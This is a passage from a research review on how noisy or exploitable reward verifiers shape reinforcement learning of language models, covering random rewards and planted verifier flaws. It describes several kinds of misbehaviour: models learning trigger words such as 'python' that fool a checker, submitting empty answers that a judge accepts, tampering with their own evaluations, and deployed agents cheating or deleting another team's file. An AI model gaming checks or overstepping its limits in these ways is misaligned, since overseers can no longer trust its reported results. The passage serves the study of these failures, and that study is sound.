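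GRPO's formula suggests why reversing individual rewards does more harm than reversing a whole group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard question are wrong. If the verifier reverses the whole group, every attempt gets a reward of 1, all the advantages are 0, and the error does no harm. If it instead reverses individual rewards 10 per cent of the time, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one wrong attempt is rewarded. If exactly one is, its advantage is about 2.6, the same as for a rare and valuable success.

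### Why noise can lower the final score

If noise affects only speed, a developer could make up for it by training longer. But developers usually train for a fixed number of updates, in which case slower learning produces a worse model. In the worked example, training with a perfect verifier reduces wrong answers from 50 to 10 per cent, while training for the same time with the noisy verifier reduces them to about 16 per cent.

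More training would close that gap, unless the developer also penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. Many developers do this to stop the model's language from degrading. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. The penalty pulls harder as the policy moves further away, and the policy stops where this pull equals the push from the rewards. A smaller J weakens the push, so the policy stops closer to the starting model.

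Suppose half of the starting model's answers are wrong, and the penalty is just strong enough to stop a policy trained with a perfect verifier from improving beyond 10 per cent wrong. By the balance equation of Rad and colleagues, the same penalty would stop a policy trained with the verifier with a J of 0.7 at about 16 per cent wrong, and one trained with a verifier with a J of 0.2 at about 34 per cent. Training for ten times as long would not lower these error rates. Rad and colleagues and Lv and colleagues trained without this penalty, so their results show the effect of noise when it does the least harm.

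A study by El Mansouri and colleagues shows a harsher case. Gupta and Joshi report that it used a fixed training length, a KL penalty and random errors, and that the errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The set-up also lacked GRPO's usual limit on how far the policy can move in one round. Restoring that limit in a short run recovered about 6 points, so not all of the loss came from the errors.

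If a developer has misjudged the verifier and J is below 0, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing completely, though the policy still ends up worse than it began.

### When wrong labels follow the model's own mistakes

In March 2026, Zhu and Kang (2026) challenged this optimism in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They studied a different kind of error, in which the verifier works properly but the answer key is wrong. They started with a set of answers that Shao and colleagues had collected as wrong from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. In a sample of 20, 8 were right, but the original key had listed only one of several valid answers or the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in another form.

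Zhu and Kang checked the whole set using GPT-5 Pro, an automatic equivalence checker and a manual check of samples. They removed 16.4 per cent of it, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Earlier researchers had overstated how well a model can learn from entirely wrong labels, because some of the labels were right.

When trained on the cleaned set of errors, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct keys, 10.0 lower on problems from AIME (an American mathematics competition) and 8.5 lower on those from AMC (an easier one). It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the keys were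 wrong to 9.8 when all of them were.

Zhu and Kang think this refutes the claim that models tolerate noise, but models learn different things from the two kinds of noise. Suppose the model answers a question correctly half the time, makes one common mistake 30 per cent of the time, and makes various other mistakes the remaining 20 per cent of the time.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Chance of reward, 40% random reversal | Chance of reward, key contains the common mistake |
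|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Common mistake | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Other mistakes | 20% | 40% | 0% |

The right answer still earns more on average with random reversals, but it never earns anything with the wrong key, and J for this question is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The model learns the same wrong lesson each time it attempts the question. Such errors may not cancel across questions either. If the model often forgets the negative root of a square, keys taken from its own answers will reward that mistake on many problems. Zhu and Kang found that the average reward was 149 per cent higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones, because the model already tended to give the answers in the wrong keys.

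The percentages of noise in the two studies therefore aren't comparable. Reversing half of all rewards at random removes all the information in them, whereas giving half of the questions a wrong key still leaves correct rewards for the rest. With half of the keys wrong, even the best training method that Zhu and Kang tried scored a little more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training with correct keys. Reversing 40 per cent of rewards caused a similar drop of 3.8 points in the study by Lv and colleagues.

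Zhu and Kang are right that the kind of error they study is common. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model must translate into database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples did 5 to 12 per cent worse than models trained on the corrected ones. None of the five modified training methods they tried on mathematics made up for wrong answer keys. One of the five corrects for the error rate, but a rate of 40 per cent doesn't show which keys are wrong.

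In the same study, training with answer keys made of random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 left scores 6.7 to 27.8 points below those of the untrained model. A right answer almost never matches such a key, while a wrong one occasionally matches by luck, so J is slightly below 0. Because rewards are so rare, GRPO gives each lucky match a very large advantage.

### Random rewards that raised the score

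The result hardest to reconcile with the theory comes from rewarding answers by coin toss, which, unlike a random answer key, makes no answer more likely to earn a reward than any other. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each attempt a reward of 1 with a probability of one half, whatever it contained, so J was exactly 0. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 per cent, compared with a rise of 29.1 points with correct rewards.

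The score also rose when Shao and colleagues randomly rewarded 70, 30 or 0.1 per cent of attempts, and stayed the same only when they rewarded none. But models from other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, mostly stayed the same or got worse with random rewards.

Most of the model's answers were right, so most of the rewarded ones were too, but Shao and colleagues point out that this can't be why the model improved. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, which penalises answers that score below the mean, and if most of the rewarded answers are right, so are most of the penalised ones.

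#### A habit of writing code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers. It couldn't run the code, so it wrote the output itself, often accurately. It was right 60.9 per cent of the time when it wrote code and 28.0 per cent when it didn't. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6 per cent of its answers.

If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the change in how often the model used code would alone have raised the score from 49.4 to about 59.4 per cent, a rise equal to nearly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues also had the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score by 15.0 points but lowered the scores of Llama and OLMo models.

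Shao and colleagues point to clipping as the reason random rewards favour code. Clipping normally stops one round from raising or lowering an action's probability by more than a fifth. For a rare token, both limits apply. But a token with a probability of 90 per cent can't rise by a fifth, because that would take it above 100 per cent, so the upper limit never blocks a reward for it. It can fall by a fifth, to 72 per cent, where the lower limit blocks further penalties while rewards can still push it back up. Random rewards and penalties therefore don't cancel out, and common behaviour becomes more common.

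When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, they no longer saw steady improvement over 650 updates. Performance rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance. The later, 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* makes clipping its main explanation. This explanation also fits the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, which wrote code in 92 per cent of its answers and did worse in those answers. Random rewards were the only kind that didn't clearly help it.

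#### Remembered problems

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used the same kind of random reward as Shao and colleagues, as well as an inverted reward given only for wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in its experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8 per cent. On new problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

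The results of Shao and colleagues support the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME problems, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from working out an answer to recalling it. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a question that the model had learned to work out would also meet that criterion, so the selection assumes part of what the analysis is supposed to show.

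#### A strong starting model

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the clipping account. Gupta and Joshi summarise its calculations as showing that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn from. Clipping mainly makes the policy less varied, which can lock in a poor solution as easily as a good one. The paper attributes the gains to the model's strength, because a strong model produces few wrong answers and so random rewards do it little damage. Some models outside the Qwen family also gained.

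A model's strength depends on the task, however. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on the problems it labels Operation and Counterfactual. A model family that doesn't benefit on mathematics may therefore benefit on other tasks.

### The evidence from 2026

Two later studies make these explanations easier to separate. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, which rules out remembered answers, and two saved versions of the same OLMo model. The earlier version, from the end of general pre-training, solved 2.5 per cent of the problems. The later one, which was trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, solved 13.5 per cent.

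Each version wrote a set of answers, and Mao and colleagues assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained each version on each set, with 16 runs for each combination.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Average gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.9 | 14.0% |
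| Later version | Later version | 13.7 | 57.0% |

In each pair, the two learners received identical answers and rewards, but the later version gained more. Its advantage can't come from having fewer wrong answers to reward by accident, so the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* is incomplete. The results don't refute that explanation, because both learners also gained more from the better answers.

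The average scores are a better guide than the best ones, because one run can reach 80 per cent even if many others don't improve. Even the average may partly reflect the low starting point, since a model at 13.5 per cent can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. If random training were equally likely to multiply or divide the odds of a right answer by about 7.4, the model would end at either 54 or 2 per cent. The average would be 28 per cent, a gain of about 14 points from chance alone. Mao and colleagues didn't test this possibility, and it wouldn't explain the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started near 50 per cent.

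In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, so no answer could be right, even by accident. They kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. One model's score on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in its best run. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23 per cent. So training on random tokens can strengthen a general way of responding to maths questions, provided that something in the prompt elicits it.

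Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, also emphasise the prompts. They gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and an OLMo 3 model on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 prompts on many subjects. They conclude that training on narrow prompts with random rewards can improve a model in that subject if it already tends to answer correctly. On broad prompts, random rewards strengthened all sorts of behaviour, the model's output became more random, and its abilities declined. The mathematics set was also much smaller, so repeating the same few prompts may explain some of the difference. The finding is still consistent with the original result from Shao and colleagues, who trained only on mathematics.

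No single explanation covers all of these results. Memorisation probably inflated the gains on MATH-500, but it can't explain gains on new arithmetic problems. Clipping could make random rewards favour common behaviour, though researchers dispute whether the effect is large enough to explain the gains. In all the successful cases, the model could already do much of the task but often failed to use that ability.

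Rad and colleagues' theory leaves this out because it treats each question separately and sorts answers only into right and wrong. A habit such as writing code affects thousands of questions at once. If something other than the reward makes that habit more common, the score can rise even though J is 0.

### What the starting model never does

Even if random rewards can only bring out what a model already does, correct rewards might teach it something new. Clay and colleagues tested this with a task simple enough to measure exactly. They rewarded the model only when it produced a particular line from the film *Forrest Gump* in full.

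Qwen2-7B produced the line about 3.5 per cent of the time before training. It made no progress for 40 updates and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5 per cent, never learned it. Because these are different models, Clay and colleagues also varied the starting probability within a single model. That model learned the task quickly after extra training on the line, but failed after training that reduced the line's probability almost to zero. The researchers found similar behaviour with a problem from the 2025 AIME.

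A small difference in a behaviour's starting probability matters because it greatly changes how many groups of attempts contain the behaviour. With eight attempts per group, a behaviour that occurs 3.5 per cent of the time appears in about one group in four, compared with one in 25 for a behaviour that occurs 0.5 per cent of the time.

The obstacle disappears when the reward measures how close an attempt is to the correct answer. Clay and colleagues scored each attempt by the number of letters that would have to change to produce the target line. Models could then learn lines they had almost never produced. This was still an outcome reward because the score came only at the end, but each small improvement increased the reward. For the AIME problem, they gave partial credit for five components of the solution.

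Pass-or-fail rewards may extend what a model can do, depending on the question, because practice on easier questions may make a right answer to a harder one likely enough to appear. The evidence is mixed. Zhu and Kang found that correct answer keys increased the number of problems their model could solve in several attempts, whereas Rad and colleagues cite work in which training improved results on the first attempt but reduced the range of problems solved in many attempts.

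### What a rising score can prove

A developer who trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a new reward learns very little about that reward from a 20-point rise on MATH-500, because rewards assigned by coin toss raise the score as much. Adding a sentence about Python to the prompt produces most of the same gain, and *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a 19.4 per cent improvement from adding irrelevant text. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone claiming better reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats the untrained model given a few worked examples, a comparison that requires almost no extra resources.

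The code habit doesn't fit any of the usual categories either. It helps the model solve problems, so it isn't a superstition, and it doesn't exploit a flaw in the scoring. But it isn't competence that the reward selected for, because when a coin toss decides the reward, the average reward is the same whether or not the model writes code.

To find out what a reward taught, an experimenter needs a second run that is identical except that the rewards are random. Subtracting the gain from random rewards leaves 7.7 of the 29.1 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained with correct rewards. This subtraction is rough, because the model improved differently in the two runs. Shao and colleagues found that with correct rewards, the model at first wrote more code and then gradually less, as it became better at solving problems in ordinary language. With random rewards, it kept writing code, a difference that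 the total score would not have revealed.

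## Scoring flaws that a model can learn to trigger

Unlike random errors, many verifier errors depend on what the model writes. If a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word, the model can learn to write that word, and the verifier will then make the same mistake every time. Training therefore changes the error rate, so a rate measured beforehand soon stops applying.

### One planted flaw at a time

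Real verifiers often have several flaws at once, and developers rarely know which of the rewarded answers were right. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by planting one flaw at a time in a correct verifier and using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always check. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO for 500 updates, each based on four attempts at each of 64 new sums. They recorded true accuracy alongside the reward, then tested each trained model on 500 fresh sums.

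The untrained models got 20.6 and 16.2 per cent right. The table shows their accuracy after training, in per cent.

| Planted flaw | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Rewards half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
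| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

When a scoring flaw causes only a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up close to where it would have with a correct verifier. Random errors had this effect, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts. Rejecting a common format did too, because the models stopped using the format and then received accurate rewards. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English caused only a long delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both still had to solve the problems, since no wrong answer earned a reward. OLMo's result when the verifier rejected half of its right answers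 only loosely counts as a delay, because it was still 13.5 points behind when training ended.

In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stops rising too soon. With the verifier that accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned a reward by about the 50th update, so the models had almost nothing left to learn from.

In a collapse, accuracy falls, and with "python" it fell almost to zero.

### What came with the word

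Both words earned the full reward whether or not the answer was right, but their effects differed because of what the models did next. Models that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the sum step by step, while models that wrote "python" wrote a short program instead. They couldn't run the program, so they made up the output, and the number was nearly always wrong.

Suppose a model tries a sum four times under the "python" verifier. It works by hand three times, getting one right and two wrong, and once it writes a program and invents the result. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which give advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Working by hand averages −0.33 and the program gets +1, even though the only right answer came from working by hand. Repeated over thousands of sums, these updates teach the model to write programs instead of doing the arithmetic.

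Learning stops once nearly every attempt contains the trigger. By then, a model trained with "Certainly" still does arithmetic, but one trained with "python" has stopped. A single "Certainly" rollout contains both proxy exploitation, in the opening word, and a real but incomplete skill, in the arithmetic that follows. Some of Qwen's rise from 20.6 to 64.3 per cent may reflect more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic, because the untrained model already scored 53.3 per cent when its answers were sampled less randomly.

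The harm also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improved with random rewards, was right more often when it wrote code, so the "python" flaw might do it much less damage. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect. But the verifier that accepted near misses hurt this model more than the other two, and the model's accuracy collapsed at all but the tightest tolerance.

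### Two ways to predict the damage

Egashira and colleagues looked for something they could measure before training that would predict the outcome. They take attempts by the untrained model, score them with the correct verifier and calculate each attempt's advantage. A trigger's conditional advantage is then:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the attempts that contain the trigger

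If one of four attempts is right, the true advantages are +1.73 for that attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. A phrase that appears in the right attempt and one wrong attempt has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58) ÷ 2, or about +0.58. If it appears only in two wrong attempts, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A positive value means the phrase tends to accompany right answers. The second predictor is the trigger's initial frequency, which is the share of the untrained model's attempts that contain it.

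They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in between 5 and 15 per cent of the untrained model's attempts. Of these, 29 had a positive conditional advantage and 22 a negative one. Four examples show the main patterns:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
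| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To say the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To say the phrase while adding correctly |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve the sum without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt and never answer |

Phrases that accompany right answers usually lead to a plateau, even if they are rare at first, because the model learns them along with the correct method. Phrases that accompany wrong answers lead to collapse if they are common and mostly disappear if they are rare.

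The rare, unhelpful phrases may disappear because the model gets better at sums before they can spread. When a model gets 20 per cent of sums right, an attempt with the trigger earns 0.8 more on average than one without it. Once the model gets 90 per cent right, the difference is only 0.1, so a phrase that is still rare by then brings little extra reward.

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, so frequency and ease of copying could both contribute to the difference between 89 and 2 per cent. The model could copy "reason step by" from the prompt, but not "let me verify". Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as a product of conditional advantage and frequency, but multiplying them doesn't put these four phrases in the right order.

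### Why the overall error rate misleads

The verifier that rewarded half of all wrong answers at random made far more mistakes at the start than the one with the "python" flaw. Yet Qwen ended at 82.2 per cent when trained with the random verifier and at 0.6 per cent with the "python" one. Youden's J would have been higher for the "python" verifier at the start, because it is close to 1 while almost no attempts contain the word. J falls towards 0 only as the model learns to write "python" every time.

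A stricter verifier can make training worse. Egashira and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, then changed it to accept them on only one side. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model's answers are spread evenly within 5 of a central value. If that value is 100, a verifier that accepts anything from 90 to 110 rewards every answer, so training doesn't push the model away from 100. A stricter verifier that accepts only 100 to 110 rewards half of the answers centered on 100 but all of those centered on 105, so it teaches the model to overestimate.

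How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" earned a reward only 80 per cent of the time, training slowed greatly but didn't fully collapse. At 50 per cent, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. A plausible reason is that a model earns more from arithmetic than from a trigger that works half the time once it gets more than half of its sums right. It can never earn more from arithmetic than from a trigger that always works.

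When one update in every ten used the correct verifier, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. The "python" flaw was harder to counter and needed the correct verifier in every second update. The models mostly kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then rewarded every answer, which gave no learning signal, so the models learned arithmetic from the correct verifier.

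Egashira and colleagues found the same three patterns when they repeated the main experiments with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo. But each planted word was unusually easy to exploit, because it worked on every sum and a model needed no other trick.

### Test suites with gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied flaws that nobody had planted. (This is not the Zhang who surveyed credit assignment.) MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in five others. Each run lasted 400 updates, and everything else was the same in both groups. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons before seeing the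 results, along with a rule that a loss below 1.5 percentage points would count as small.

The models trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the models trained on the stricter tests. On 292 separate problems, they scored only 0.20 points lower (90 per cent interval from 0.74 lower to 0.42 higher). About 15 per cent of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and this share barely changed during training.

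The extra reward was therefore mostly measurement error, and a developer who looked only at training scores would have overestimated the model. The finding that the weak tests did little harm is only limited reassurance, because the models didn't learn much in either case. By Zhang's figures, training improved accuracy on the separate problems by only about 2 points. The results can't quite exclude a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of that gain.

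Zhang also preregistered a test of whether 400 updates were too few for the model to find the gaps, using runs of 800 updates on two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The share of groups in which only wrong programs passed didn't grow in either model. The evidence is good for DeepSeek but weaker for Llama, where the experiment had a nearly two-in-three chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points. Both models were also trained on the same 250 exercises as before, so the longer runs don't show what would happen with new tasks.

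The stricter tests had faults of their own. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them in the Qwen runs and found that only about 48 per cent were really wrong. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise didn't allow, required one particular convention or timed out. Counting every failure on the stricter tests would therefore have greatly exaggerated the problem. Zhang's estimate of the share that were really wrong started at 69 per cent and fell as the classification improved.

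### Why the gaps were hard to exploit

Zhang points out that a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a right one. If both occur in a group, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so it does not favour the wrong one. It favours wrong programs only when no right program passes, which happened in about 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one pass.

Equal rewards can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong sum containing "Certainly" also earned no more than a right one. The bigger difference is that "Certainly" works on every sum, while a gap in one exercise's tests helps only on that exercise. A program that mishandles empty lists may pass because no test includes one, but the same mistake earns nothing on an exercise about dates. Also, no single addition would turn a failing program into a passing one, because a wrong program still has to give the right output on the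 original tests, which often takes most of the work of writing a correct one.

The wrong programs fit this account. On the exercise that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. A search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. The models had made the same kinds of mistake before training. On 9 of the 11 exercises examined, among programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones, the typical wrong output was at least as common before training as after. The weak tests rewarded mistakes that the models already made, and training didn't turn those mistakes into a strategy.

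Developers can find such gaps before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from each untrained model and measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For Qwen, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false rewards during training. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the false rewards.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

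A model judge is more likely than a test suite to have a flaw that works on every question, because the same network reads every answer. Gupta and Joshi's review describes several such cases. In one, Zhao and colleagues found that stock phrases introducing reasoning but containing none could sway the judge. After training, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs consisted of one such phrase. In tests without training, Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 81 per cent of these non-answers, while OpenAI's o1 accepted 6 per cent. Larger judges did not reliably reject more of them.

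In Li's experiments, a judge gave each mathematics answer a yes or no. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 updates to submit nothing. At that rate, a developer who tried such a judge once would have had a one in two chance of seeing no problem, and three trial runs would all have looked fine one time in eight.

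Li then trained the judge to reject the outputs that had fooled it. This prevented the collapses and cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. But a new search still found short outputs that the improved judge accepted between 9 and 31 per cent of the time. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the policy learned to exploit a judge that writes out an assessment, but not one that only classifies answers as right or wrong.

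An ordinary scoring program that checks only part of a task can have a flaw that models can exploit on every problem. Helff and colleagues asked models to find a general rule behind a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the rule gave those examples their correct labels. Some models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and reward and true performance began to diverge after about 250 updates. A second check that renamed the objects without changing the logic kept reward and true performance close together.

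Using a stronger judge may not solve the problem if the policy is also strong. Zhang had two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, assess programs that had passed the weak MBPP tests. Given a right and a wrong program by a small model, DeepSeek would rate the right one higher 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For its own programs, the figure was only 62 per cent. The large models' mistakes were probably harder to spot. Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the drop, because each judge did about equally badly on the other's programs. The result is suggestive at best, because it comes from only two judges and one set of exercises.

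### Hacking learned from examples

A model can also learn an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often start by training a model on another model's worked attempts, and some of those attempts may contain cheating. Khalifa and colleagues tested this in a setting where the model could tamper with the program that ran its tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 1.2 per cent of the worked attempts contained hacking. Two of the six models trained on them, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all.

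Without the worked attempts, two of eight models still learned to hack, compared with two of six with them. That difference is too small to show that the worked attempts made hacking more likely. They may have made it more damaging, though, since the true performance of the models without them only levelled off. This would fit the finding on initial frequency, because examples make a behaviour more common before the reward can reinforce it. Removing worked attempts that had failed the true task prevented the inherited hacking.

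A model may also return to an exploit it seemed to have abandoned. Wu and Tang trained models that could tamper with their own evaluation. The models' first efforts to tamper failed and they went back to ordinary solutions, but later they tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, eventually hacked in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and solved 1.2 per cent of the problems. Wu and Tang then reduced the credit for attempts in which the model's internal activity resembled taking a shortcut. Hacking fell to 24.9 per cent, and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0 per cent.

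### Cheating by current models

The training experiments mostly used small models. Public evidence about the large models people use today comes mainly from tests of finished products. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

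Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than proxy exploitation. It includes tampering with the scoring, but also crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was using. That is bad conduct, but it would be proxy exploitation only if a flaw in the scoring rewarded it.

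All 20 models faced the same scenarios, so the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent must come largely from the models and how their developers trained them. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reached a similar conclusion from its tests of hacking skills. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute thinks that training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating, as does raw capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and between 11.4 and 14.1 per cent for three GPT-5 models. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the model that monitors the runs can miss cases. Its figures and Gray Swan's can't be read as a trend because the tasks and definitions differ.

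Testing a finished model can't show which part of its training determined how often it cheats. A model that cheats often may have been rewarded for it, or may have copied it from examples, as two of Khalifa's models did. If a model rarely cheats, the verifiers used in training may have been sound, or its developer may have later trained it to stop cheating.

Cheating rates also vary with instructions and context, even when the model is unchanged. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on security tasks and found that strict instructions cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more under some of the instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents, found that 33 per cent cheated when shown an empty record of their teammates' work, compared with 94 per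 cent when the record contained a cheat that had been accepted. Efroni (2026) warns that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* builds loopholes into its tasks and uses a program to detect when agents exploit them.

To find out what a flawed reward taught a model, researchers need to train one copy with the flawed verifier and another with a repaired one, then compare both with the untrained model. Zhang did this for short exercises. Gupta and Joshi searched for studies up to September 2026 and found none on how flawed verification affects training for long agent tasks. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

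The evidence for long tasks comes from audits, which show that scoring flaws exist. In one, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. In another, 13 leading models exploited the scripts that graded their tool use, at rates from 0 to 22.3 per cent.

The experiments on short tasks suggest two possible outcomes for a coding agent that works for 64 turns. It may not learn to exploit the tests, because each repository's tests have their own gaps, as in MBPP, where such gaps were hard to exploit. Or it may learn to, because an agent with tools may be able to access the tests themselves, and a trick that works on the tests in one repository could work in all of them, as "Certainly" worked on every sum. Rewards for honest solutions are also scarce on hard bugs, and Wu and Tang's models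 went back to hacking when such rewards were scarce. Testing which outcome occurs would take a lot of compute. Golubev and colleagues initially used 3,000 long attempts in each round of training, and repeating Zhang's design, with five runs for each of two test suites, would take ten such training runs.

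## Habits that accompany success without causing it

A habit can take hold during training even if it has no effect on the reward. For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock moved a food hopper into reach about every 15 seconds, whatever the birds were doing. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers counting them agreed perfectly. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads from side to side.

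Skinner attributed these habits to accident. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when the next food arrives. Short intervals between feedings work best, because a bird that waits a minute makes many turns that no food follows. Once a habit was strong, however, it needed little reinforcement to persist. After Skinner stopped the timed feedings, one bird hopped from foot to foot more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hop returned when feeding resumed. After Skinner extinguished it a second time and resumed feeding again, the bird began walking about the cage instead and never went back to hopping.

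### A dispute about pigeons

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what each bird did each second between feedings. Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or pecked at the floor. They had usually stopped well before the next feeding, so accidental pairing with food can't easily explain this behavior. Only what the birds did in the last few seconds before a feeding regularly coincided with the food's arrival.

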